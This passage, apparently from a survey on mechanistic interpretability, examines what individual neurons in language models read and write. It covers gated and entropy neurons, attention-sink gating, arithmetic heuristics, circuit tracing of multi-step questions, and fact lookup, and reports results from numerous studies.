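The depletion neuron in the case studies concerns the word "again". Its output vector points towards "again", and both of its reading vectors point away from it. From the weights alone, one would expect the two readings usually to have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, checked this on about 20 million tokens and recorded each combination of signs separately:

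| Gate reading | Linear reading | Effect on "again" | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Promotes it (activation up to 3.48) | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Suppresses it (activation down to −5.12) | Before words like "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| Negative | Negative | Weakly promotes it (activation up to 1.58) | Where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |
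| Negative | Positive | Weakly suppresses it | No obvious pattern |

The second row accounts for 67.7% of tokens, so the neuron usually does the opposite of what its weights suggest. The third row is the easiest to interpret and also contradicts the neuron's class, because this depletion neuron makes "again" more likely when it is already likely. These activations are too weak to appear among the neuron's strongest examples.

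The third row depends on Swish's slight dip below zero, which researchers often ignore. Because of this dip, two negative readings multiply to a small positive activation. Small negative values can matter elsewhere too. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that setting only the negative inputs of about 1% of neurons per layer to zero harmed the model's grammar more than other changes that damaged its general text prediction equally.

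There are signs that the problem extends beyond the "again" neuron. Gerstner and Schütze report that the more closely a neuron's output vector matches its linear reading vector, the less often its gate reading is positive. A negative gate reading reverses the neuron's effect, so a conditional enrichment neuron may enrich strongly on a few tokens and deplete weakly on many others.

Oh and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in OLMo-1B, which also has gated neurons. They measured how each neuron's activation responds to small changes in the residual stream on real text, then compared the average response with the neuron's output vector. In the first layers, the strongest neurons seemed to amplify what they read according to the raw weights, but to oppose it according to the measured responses.

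In the team's own non-gated models, the weights and the measured responses nearly always gave the same sign. In the largest of these models, which has 405 million parameters, the share of neurons that wrote against the direction they responded to rose from about half before training to 83% after. The team has no explanation for this increase.

Readable weights can also fail to explain what activates a neuron. One neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied has a gate vector that responds to "officials" and "investigators", a linear reading vector associated with words like "allegedly", and an output vector associated with police and courts. This looks like a neuron for news reports about crime. But they found it because it is active on "Philippines", and they could not explain how that relates to crime reporting.

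### Do descriptions of both sides predict more?

If a neuron's inputs and outputs both matter, a description that uses both should predict its behaviour better than a description of only one. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They had a language model describe units using one or more of three kinds of evidence: the texts that most activate the unit, the top and bottom tokens of its vocabulary projection, and the tokens whose logits changed most when they held the unit's activation high.

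Each description faced two tests:

- **Input test.** Another language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average.
- **Output test.** The model under study writes text while the researchers hold the unit's activation high, then does the same for two other units. A judge sees the three sets of text and passes the description if it picks the right set.

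Guessing would pass the input test about half the time and the output test a third of the time. Most of the units were features learned by sparse autoencoders, the dictionary-building tool described earlier, but the study also covered 2,560 ordinary neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 80 from each layer. These are the neurons' results on the input test, with margins of error between one and two percentage points:

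| Evidence behind the description | Neurons that passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6% |
| Activating texts, best of several descriptions | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% |
| Changes in logits | 74% |
| Activating texts and vocabulary projection | 86.7% |
| Activating texts and changes in logits | 87.2% |

Knowing what a neuron promotes helps predict what activates it: the vocabulary projection alone beats guessing by about 21 points. But once a description draws on texts that activate the neuron, adding evidence about its output improves the score by only one or two points, which is within or close to the margin of error. Choosing the best of several input descriptions helped more. A description can also pass the test while missing most of what activates a neuron.

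On the output test, descriptions based on outputs usually did better than those based on activating texts. Combinations of all three kinds of evidence did best, so two-sided descriptions do predict more overall. But the best descriptions of units in MLP layers passed only about 45–50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the stream only gradually, which would make its units harder to steer. The test may also cause some of the failures, because it holds one activation high at every position, which is unlike anything the model does on ordinary text.

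The study's main example is a good argument for looking at both a feature's inputs and its outputs. The feature is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither fact is a satisfactory description by itself, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To see how common such cases are, the team compared input and output descriptions for 100 learned features from Gemma 2 2B. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. In another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13% the two had no clear relation. The descriptions had all passed both tests, so the results probably make features look more orderly than they are.

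*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) suggests that few features have both interpretable inputs and interpretable outputs. Each learned feature in Gemma 2 2B and 9B received an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text, and an output score, for how clearly it affects what the model writes. Most features scored high on at most one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 41%, because that earlier comparison was of features whose descriptions had already passed tests for both input and output.

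These percentages don't carry over directly to neurons. Training pushes learned features to be active rarely, which tends to make them easier to interpret, but it puts no such pressure on neurons, which often respond to several things. An autoencoder also has to reproduce the activations it reads, which pushes its features to write something similar to what they detect. If these features are still usually interpretable on only one side, input or output, most neurons are unlikely to be interpretable on both. The two sides of a neuron also need separate tests, because a good description of one is little evidence of whether the other has one.

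What many neurons write may be hard to describe because they have little direct effect on the model's output. Oh and colleagues measured how far every neuron in their 405-million-parameter models moved the next-token logits. Only about one in twelve moved them by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten of all neurons fell below that threshold, wrote against what they read, and changed what neurons in later layers read.

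The cutoff is strict for a single neuron because thousands of small effects can add up to a large one, so the figure of one in twelve is not the share of neurons with any direct effect. The figure also comes from small, non-gated models. The neurons' effects on later layers also faded with distance. After four layers, a neuron's contribution was about three fifths as strong as it would have been if the residual stream had carried it forward unchanged, and after twelve layers it was about a fifth as strong.

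## What do neurons do when their output is meant for later layers?

Vocabulary projection is of little use for neurons that barely affect the logits directly. Researchers have worked out the effects of a few kinds of these neurons by looking at the component that receives the neuron's output.

### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium. Despite its large weights, the neuron ranked 15th, in the last layer, had almost no direct effect on the prediction, and its effect varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model.

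No neurons or attention heads come after the last layer, but the final normalisation does, and the earlier calculations left it out. Suppose it rescales the residual stream to a length of 5, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "Dublin" and (0, 1, 0) for "Cork". The third coordinate then has no direct effect on either token's logit.

1. Without the neuron, the stream is (4, 3, 0), which already has length 5. The logits are 4 and 3, and softmax gives "Dublin" a probability of 73%.
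2. The neuron adds (0, 0, 12). The stream becomes (4, 3, 12), which has length 13.
3. Normalisation multiplies everything by 5/13, which gives about (1.54, 1.15, 4.62).
4. The logits are now 1.54 and 1.15, and the probability of "Dublin" is about 60%.

"Dublin" is still the top prediction, but its probability is lower. If we kept the scaling factor from step 1, the logits would stay at 4 and 3, and the neuron would seem to have no effect.

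Gurnee and colleagues named these *entropy neurons*, after entropy, the measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism in GPT-2 small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once with the final normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale held fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where fixing the scale sometimes removed all but a small fraction of the effect.

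The same team found that these six neurons write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions in the stream that have almost no effect on any logit. The unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so its shape doesn't force any direction to have so little effect. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

On ordinary text, the strongest of the six neurons hedges GPT-2's predictions. It slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 is right and lowers it when GPT-2 is confidently wrong. For example, in a text containing the misspelling "Mesotheraphy", GPT-2 confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

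The neuron matters most in repeated text, which the model can predict confidently using induction heads. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. Capping two other entropy neurons in the same way slightly raised the entropy. When they disabled three induction heads, the strongest neuron's activation dropped almost to its level on the first copy, so it seems to respond to a signal from those heads that the text is repeating.

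Listing the tokens this neuron promotes would not show what it does. It can still be fairly described in terms of the model's input and output: it is active when the text repeats, and it makes the prediction less certain. This works provided that "output" includes the shape of the whole distribution. Entropy neurons are therefore better evidence against vocabulary projection as a method than against the endpoint claim.

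Entropy neurons are also rare. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) counted fewer than 2 in 1,000 last-layer neurons as entropy neurons, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They ablated these neurons on prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". In Phi-1.5, this changed the source of the model's answers more than ablating almost any of 100 random sets of neurons did, but the changes were small. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to copying the prompt, against 0.3% for the random sets. Among answers based on the model's own knowledge, 0.4% switched, against 0.2% for the random sets.

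Large weights don't reliably identify entropy neurons, since the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than its other neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so these neurons can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons that adjusts confidence by changing the logits themselves. These *token frequency neurons* shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The neuron's top tokens would look like rare words with nothing else in common.

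### Neurons that switch attention heads off

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) describes components that pass information along directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Stolfo and colleagues note that the paper connects these directions with the *attention sink*, the tendency of many attention heads to put most of their weight on a text's first token.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. The first token is a convenient choice because heads copy very little from it. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the first token's output vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If we treat it as zero, then, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out, attention to the first token works as a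 gate:

head's output ≈ (1 − A) × (its output if it ignored the first token),

where A is the weight on the first token.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that operate this gate. A head scores each token by the dot product of a query, computed from the current residual stream, and a key, computed from the stream at that token. A neuron with output vector v shifts the query by Wv, where W is the head's query matrix. Its effect on the first token's score, per unit of activation and up to a constant, is therefore

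h = (Wv) · k,

where k is the first token's key. A positive h turns the head down, and a negative h turns it up.

For example, suppose a head puts a weight of 0.2 on the first token, 0.6 on "Ireland" and 0.2 on "capital". If a neuron adds 3 to the first token's score, the weights become about 0.83, 0.12 and 0.04. The head still attends three times as much to "Ireland" as to "capital", but its output is about a fifth as large.

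Their main example is neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium, which acts on head 0 in layer 5. When they removed the neuron's contribution from the input to that head alone, the head's attention to the first token fell and its output grew, as the formula predicts. They give five more examples but don't estimate how many neurons work this way. They suggest thinking of such neurons as carrying out an action rather than representing a property of the text.

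"Switches off head 0 in layer 5" is a precise description, but it explains little unless we know what the head does. The head may not do much, since *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with very high attention to the first token has minimal impact. But a head that is off almost everywhere could still matter in the few places where it is on, and an average over ordinary text would hardly show this.

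Other neurons help create the sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that give the first token an unusually long residual vector, which is associated with the attention it receives. These neurons also respond when a text repeats one token many times. Their input condition is very simple, but their output serves to change how heads at other positions distribute their attention.

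### Arithmetic neurons that become readable after attention

Attention heads also copy neurons' outputs to other positions. Given "3+5=", a model predicts "8" at the equals sign. A neuron that is active at "3" has no direct effect on that prediction, whatever its output vector, because the unembedding at "=" uses only the residual stream at "=". The neuron's output can affect the prediction only through attention heads, which multiply it by their weights.

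Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, applied this multiplication before projecting neurons onto the vocabulary. They studied Llama-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each. These are some of the top tokens they found with and without the attention weights of layer 15:

| Vector | Projected directly | Projected after layer 15's attention weights |
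|---|---|---|
| Output vector of neuron 4072, layer 12 | "rd", "quarters", "PO", "Constraint" | "III", "three", "3", "triple" |
| Embedding of "3" | "rd", "rum", "quarters", "Af" | "three", "RGB", "triple", "triangle" |

Yu and Ananiadou treat the direct projections as uninterpretable, but "rd" is a natural continuation of "3", as in "3rd". Similarly, "th" is at the top of the direct projection of the embedding of "5". The direct path from a token to the logits at its own position helps predict the next token, so both columns may be correct. The first would describe an effect on the prediction right after "3", and the second an effect on a later prediction.

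To find out how much such neurons matter, the team multiplied the output vectors of all 176,128 neurons in the first 16 layers by the weights of each attention layer up to layer 16. They selected the neurons whose resulting top 50 tokens included enough related to numbers or arithmetic operations. They then ablated all of these neurons and tested the model on single-digit addition and subtraction.

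| Related tokens required | Neurons that qualified | Share of neurons in the first 16 layers | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10,426 | 5.9% | 68.4% |
| At least 2 | 1,953 | 1.1% | 53.9% |
| At least 3 | 510 | 0.3% | 43.4% |

Yu and Ananiadou appear to report these falls relative to the model's original accuracy, since elsewhere they describe a drop from 78.9% to 35.6% as a 54.9% decrease. If so, a fall of 68.4% would leave the model with slightly less than a third of its original accuracy.

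Ablating 1,953 random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by only 2.6%. The largest set was for division, where ablating the 10,426 chosen neurons cut accuracy by 82.1% and ablating the same number of random ones cut it by 5.1%. Since the original accuracy was 78.9%, that would leave about 14% after ablating the chosen neurons and 75% after ablating the random ones. The team found the same pattern for subtraction in another model, GPT-J.

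These neurons clearly matter for arithmetic, but one related token among 50 is a loose standard for calling a neuron readable. With so many attention layers to try, some neurons will pass by chance. The 510 neurons that met the strictest standard are better evidence. Random neurons are also an easy comparison, because many are probably inactive on short arithmetic prompts. Comparing the chosen neurons with others equally active on digits would be a harder test.

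The late neurons for the same task fit the endpoint claim much better. One in layer 28 promotes "8", "eight", "VIII" and "huit". Yet these neurons also affect each other. The output vector of a layer 19 neuron that promotes "eight" lines up with the reading vectors of two later neurons that promote it too. Among the 99 most important late neurons for each sum, ablating just one in the lowest layer reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8%. The list of tokens that such a neuron promotes is accurate, but it leaves out the neuron's effect on other neurons.

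### The same route in an image model

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured more systematically how neurons affect the output through later attention layers. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. Its image half is a transformer that divides a picture into patches and takes its output from an extra position called the class token. Direct effects explain little about its neurons, because the MLP layers' direct contributions hardly vary from image to image. Ablating neurons isn't very informative either, because other neurons compensate.

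They therefore defined a neuron's *second-order effect* as the part that passes through a single later attention head and then goes straight to the output:

second-order effect = Σ (activation at a patch × attention to that patch) × (PWv).

The sum runs over all patches and all later heads. v is the neuron's output vector, W is the linear map that a head applies to what it copies, and P maps the result into the space that CLIP shares between images and text. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

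Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 (of 12) with their averages, and CLIP's accuracy at classifying images fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations, which is the ordinary form of ablation and lets later layers respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. The ordinary ablation therefore made these neurons look less important than they were.

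Each neuron's second-order effect mattered for less than 2% of images, and approximating it with a single direction in the shared space left accuracy almost unchanged. The team could therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of texts, which for one neuron included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". Each text is readable, but the full description is long because the team needed 128 texts per neuron to bring accuracy close to its original level.

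The descriptions have some predictive value. The team used them to generate images containing misleading associations, and for dog and deer, about 23% of these images fooled CLIP, compared with about 6% of images based on the neurons' overall indirect effects. For the other four pairs of classes, only 5% to 8% of the images based on the descriptions fooled CLIP.

The second-order effects were large only in moderately late layers, mainly 8 to 10, so earlier neurons presumably act through longer paths. The method also leaves out a neuron's effect on where heads attend, and attention-deactivation neurons work through that effect.

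No one seems to have repeated this measurement directly in a language model. CLIP's small direct effects wouldn't carry over completely, because a language model makes a prediction at every position, and many late neurons promote or suppress particular tokens there. The closest evidence comes from *ADAG* (2026), which traces contributions to predictions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In early layers, the neurons that contribute most to a prediction tend to be further from it in the text. A neuron at an earlier token can affect the prediction only through attention, so attention probably carries much of the early neurons' effect in this model. The result doesn't show how many steps this route has or whether people could interpret the information passed along it.

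### Deleting and swapping layers

Experiments on whole layers are much coarser, but they cover every neuron. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports that models with 12 to 48 layers kept 72–95% of their original top predictions when researchers deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining.

The damage from deleting or swapping layers depended on their depth. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread widely over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, though not in GPT-2. Models tolerated both changes well in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that deleting any layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text.

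Partly on the basis of these results, the team proposed that models work in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Builds up properties of the text | Classifiers trained on the residual stream are best at telling a word's senses apart in the middle layers |
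| Prediction ensembling | Turns these properties into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens becomes more confident |
| Residual sharpening | Removes what the prediction no longer needs | Suppression neurons appear, and MLP outputs grow |

If this is right, neurons in roughly the first half of a model work mainly on quantities that later layers will use. The evidence for the second stage is fairly weak. Even in the best layers, the classifiers were right only a little over 60% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. The other evidence is that the logit lens gives low-confidence predictions in these layers, but it decodes them poorly in some models, so the low confidence could partly reflect the tool. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the published version, describes the four stages as a hypothesis.

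Neurons in the middle layers could matter even though models tolerate the deletion of a middle layer. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the logit for "Dublin", which starts at 0, while "Cork" has a logit of 3. Deleting any one layer leaves "Dublin" ahead by 4 to 3, so each layer looks unnecessary, but deleting all three puts "Cork" ahead. Lad and colleagues suggest that models tolerate deletions because several paths contribute to the same prediction. Many next tokens are also easy to guess, so a middle layer could be important for the hard ones and still have little effect on average performance.

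If most neurons in a middle layer relied on what the layer just before had written, swapping the two layers should do serious damage. The damage was mild, which is evidence against a long chain of reasoning in which every layer takes one step. Neurons could still read what much earlier layers wrote, or write for much later ones, because a swap leaves those connections in place. The first layer is the clearest example of neurons whose output is for later layers, since it is the furthest from the output and every model needed it.

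### What counts as an output?

A defender of the endpoint claim could reply that these neurons do have readable effects, which researchers can find by looking at later components. For example, neuron 3594 switches off an attention head, and the shallow arithmetic neurons supply "three" to a later position. If "output" means whatever a later component reads, perhaps most neurons do have interpretable inputs and outputs.

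The reply is right that a neuron can be readable even if its vocabulary projection is flat or meaningless. But except for entropy neurons, whose effect is on the model's actual predictions, the reply doesn't defend the part of the endpoint claim about output tokens. Knowing that a neuron supplies "three" at the equals sign isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer 8, 15 or −2, because that depends on what later neurons do with the "three". Only the readability claim remains, and it is compatible with most neurons computing intermediate quantities. The reply doesn't support the black-box claim either, because researchers found these descriptions only by studying the components in between.

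Even the readability claim needs a rule for choosing which later component to look at. In Llama-7B, a first-layer neuron is followed by 992 attention heads and 341,248 neurons in later layers. Searching that many components would probably turn up a readable effect for almost any neuron by chance. A convincing description would also have to show that the chosen component carries a large share of the neuron's effect on real text.

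## What do neurons do between question and answer on a traced task?

A model can answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, without writing "Texas" first. Researchers look for neurons that represent Texas in the intermediate steps by tracing a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Most of this work has used learned features instead of neurons, because researchers believed neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested that belief on Llama 3.1 8B.

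### A few hundred neurons for choosing a verb

The first task was subject-verb agreement. The verb should be "have" after "The secretaries near the cars" and "has" after "The secretary near the cars". The score m is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the incorrect form. The task used four kinds of sentence, each with 300 pairs for choosing neurons and 40 held-out pairs for testing.

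To choose the neurons, the team estimated how much each one contributes to the score:

attribution = (activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × (change in m per unit of activation)

If a neuron's activation is 4 on the plural sentence and 1 on the singular one, and m rises by 0.1 per unit of activation, the neuron's attribution is 0.3. The 0.1 is a gradient, which a computer can calculate for all neurons at once, without ablating them one by one. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be inaccurate for larger ones in a nonlinear model. A standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several activation values, in this case ten.

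RelP, the method that worked best, needs only one calculation. It holds the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the multiplier inside Swish fixed at their values for the current text, which makes most of the model linear. It also halves the credit that passes through a gated neuron, because the neuron multiplies two readings and each would otherwise get credit for the whole product. If the readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12.

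The team then kept the neurons with the highest attributions, fixed all the others at their average activations, and ran the original model. Two numbers measure the result:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(everything but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m(nothing) is the score with every neuron fixed at its average. Faithfulness has the same form as the share of loss recovered, and a perfect circuit scores 1. Its completeness should be 0, because nothing outside it helps with the task. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron fixed, 3.8 when only the circuit works normally, and 0.2 when only the neurons outside it do. Then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

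With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features the team needed. With integrated gradients, neurons did somewhat worse than those features but still had the hundredfold advantage described earlier over the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs.

The team counts a neuron once for each token position. "The secretaries near the cars" has six positions, including a marker at the start, so the 200 are a share of about 2.75 million candidates, not of the model's 458,752 neurons. The same neuron can also fill several places in a circuit. In a larger circuit of 500 for this kind of sentence, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

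The 200 neurons in the circuit also need to determine only whether the verb is singular or plural. The neurons outside the circuit stay at their averages over similar sentences, which can already signal that a verb comes next, and the attention heads remain active.

Many neurons in the larger circuit have an interpretable role. Middle-layer neurons at the subject and the word after it mostly respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, although Transluce's automatic description of it includes "words indicating qualities or categories". The most important neurons at the last word before the verb are in very late layers and mostly concern the verb's form.

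This supports the readability claim for the neurons that matter on this task, but the endpoint claim fits less well. "Active on plural nouns" describes an input well, but a neuron at "secretaries" can affect a prediction made at "cars" only through attention. Late neurons then turn its signal into a preference for "have". These late neurons have a readable effect on output tokens, but their input is a signal from earlier layers.

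A person could read 200 neuron labels in an afternoon, but the connections between neurons are much harder to take in. When the team pruned the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, it had to keep about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement requires only one fact about the subject. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions that involve a hidden intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and gave them to the instruction-tuned version of the model. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. The team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

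| Group | Neurons | Layers, counting from 0 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The two "Texas" neurons are neuron 10965 in layer 6 and neuron 3093 in layer 21. Some labels are loose. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

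To test the groups, the team multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the change fitted the group's label. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. In most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

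Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had already found these steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features from cross-layer transcoders (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", according to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the study.

The match between two different models is impressive, but the 23 neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for and set aside more than 90% of the neurons they traced. They also chose a multiplier for each group, and multiplying by 4 or −4 may push neurons well outside their normal range.

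Their later work, *ADAG*, answers part of this objection by automating the selection. For each neuron and question, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each leading output token, including through later components. It groups neurons that are similar on both counts and has language models describe the groups. The user still chooses how many groups to make, 64 in this case. Setting some of these groups to zero had the following effects on the Dallas question:

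| Group set to zero | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin", 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas", 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin", 52.7%; "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin", 98.4% |

Removing a single group usually had little effect. "Austin" remained the top answer even without the "Dallas Texas" group, so other parts of the model must carry some of the same information. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simpler method, in which a language model sorts the traced units using their descriptions. This method recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

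ADAG describes a group of neurons by the input tokens that activate it and the output tokens it promotes, which is quite close to the kind of description in the endpoint claim. On questions about capitals, for example, one could describe the "Texas" neurons as "active because of 'Dallas', promotes 'Austin'". For eight hand-picked groups, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better on outputs (0.81 against 0.65).

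That description would fail on other questions. When the "capital city" group is set to zero, the model answers "Texas", which suggests that the Texas neurons lead to "Austin" only when the "capital city" neurons are also active. The Texas neurons are therefore like the hypothetical Ireland neuron, whose output later layers turn into "Dublin" or "euro" depending on the question. "Stands for Texas" is a better description, but Texas is an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

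The case also counts against the black-box claim, because only the experiments on the neurons between question and answer show that the model hasn't memorised "Dallas, Austin" as a pair.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

The shallow arithmetic neurons from the previous section supply numbers to the equals sign. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied what neurons at the equals sign do with those numbers, mainly in Llama 3 8B. When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. A simple classifier can't read the correct answer from the residual stream there until about layer 16, so the MLP layers in the second half of the model seem to produce it.

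The top 200 neurons in each of those layers, about 1.4% of the layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on one type of operation. Nearly half of each operation's top 200 are unique to that operation.

The team looked at each neuron's activation on every pair of numbers and at the results its output vector promotes. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and promotes the tokens for those results. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or a number falls within some range. The team calls these rules *heuristics*. Direct heuristics depend on both numbers and promote plausible results, while indirect ones depend on only one number and often write something for later layers to use.

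An automatic procedure then tested every top neuron against a list of such rules. It scored each prompt by combining the neuron's activation with its effect on the correct answer, then listed the highest-scoring prompts. It accepted a rule if the overlap between those prompts and the prompts the rule covers was above 60%. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implement at least one rule.

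With many rules to try and a threshold of 60%, some matches may be accidental. The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by about 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts. The team also removed neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage the team examined. Removing the same number of other heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

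No single neuron's rule determines the answer. A neuron that promotes every result from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and a neuron for even results would leave about half of those. The model produces the correct answer because more of the active neurons promote it, or promote it more strongly. Prompts the model answered incorrectly had slightly more matching neurons than prompts it answered correctly, so its errors don't come from too few rules applying. But those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost.

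This strongly supports the readability claim, at least for the 3,200 neurons, which are 0.7% of the model. The direct heuristics also satisfy the output half of the endpoint claim, but their inputs are less clear. Anyone can check the condition "active when the result is between 150 and 180", but only by doing the subtraction that the neurons were supposed to explain, because the result isn't in the text. A map of the neuron's activations shows which prompts activate it, but not how its input came to depend on the difference between the two numbers.

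This is again evidence against the black-box claim, since the answers alone don't show whether the model adds up many small preferences or uses the method children learn at school. Knowing which it does helps predict where it will fail and explain why. Nikankin and colleagues didn't study models that split numbers into single digits, which may work differently.

### A lookup that nobody could read

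The Fact Finding project at Google DeepMind chose a task that may have no intermediate steps, recalling which sport an athlete plays. Pythia 2.8B completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The project studied about 1,500 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football.

The input and output of the lookup are both interpretable. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then process the sum of the two names. After layer 6, a direction in the residual stream indicates the sport, and later attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt. The team could remove almost everything else and still recover the sport for 86% of athletes. They still had to explain how some 50,000 neurons in five layers turn a name into a sport.

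The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise names. A neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is active only if both names are present. Each neuron could do this for several athletes and write everything the model knows about them. The hypothesis made three predictions, and all of them failed:

- The five layers should work independently. But cutting the connections between them did substantial damage, especially for connections from layer 2.
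- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact said almost nothing about its importance for another. The one exception was a pair of facts that were both years.
- The neurons that affect the answer should do the combining themselves. The team measured combination as the activation on "Michael Jordan", minus the activations when only one of the names is present, plus the activation when neither is. This is 0 for a neuron that merely adds up evidence from the two names and 1 for the ideal neuron above. In the typical neuron, only about 23% of the effect arose in its own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input.

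The second hypothesis was that early layers scramble the names, much as a computer program hashes a key before looking it up. If a neuron simply adds up evidence from the first and last names, its inputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must have the same sum as its inputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". It therefore can't respond to both basketball players without also responding to at least one of the invented names. Scrambling would avoid this problem by giving each full name its own code, and later layers could assign a sport to each code.

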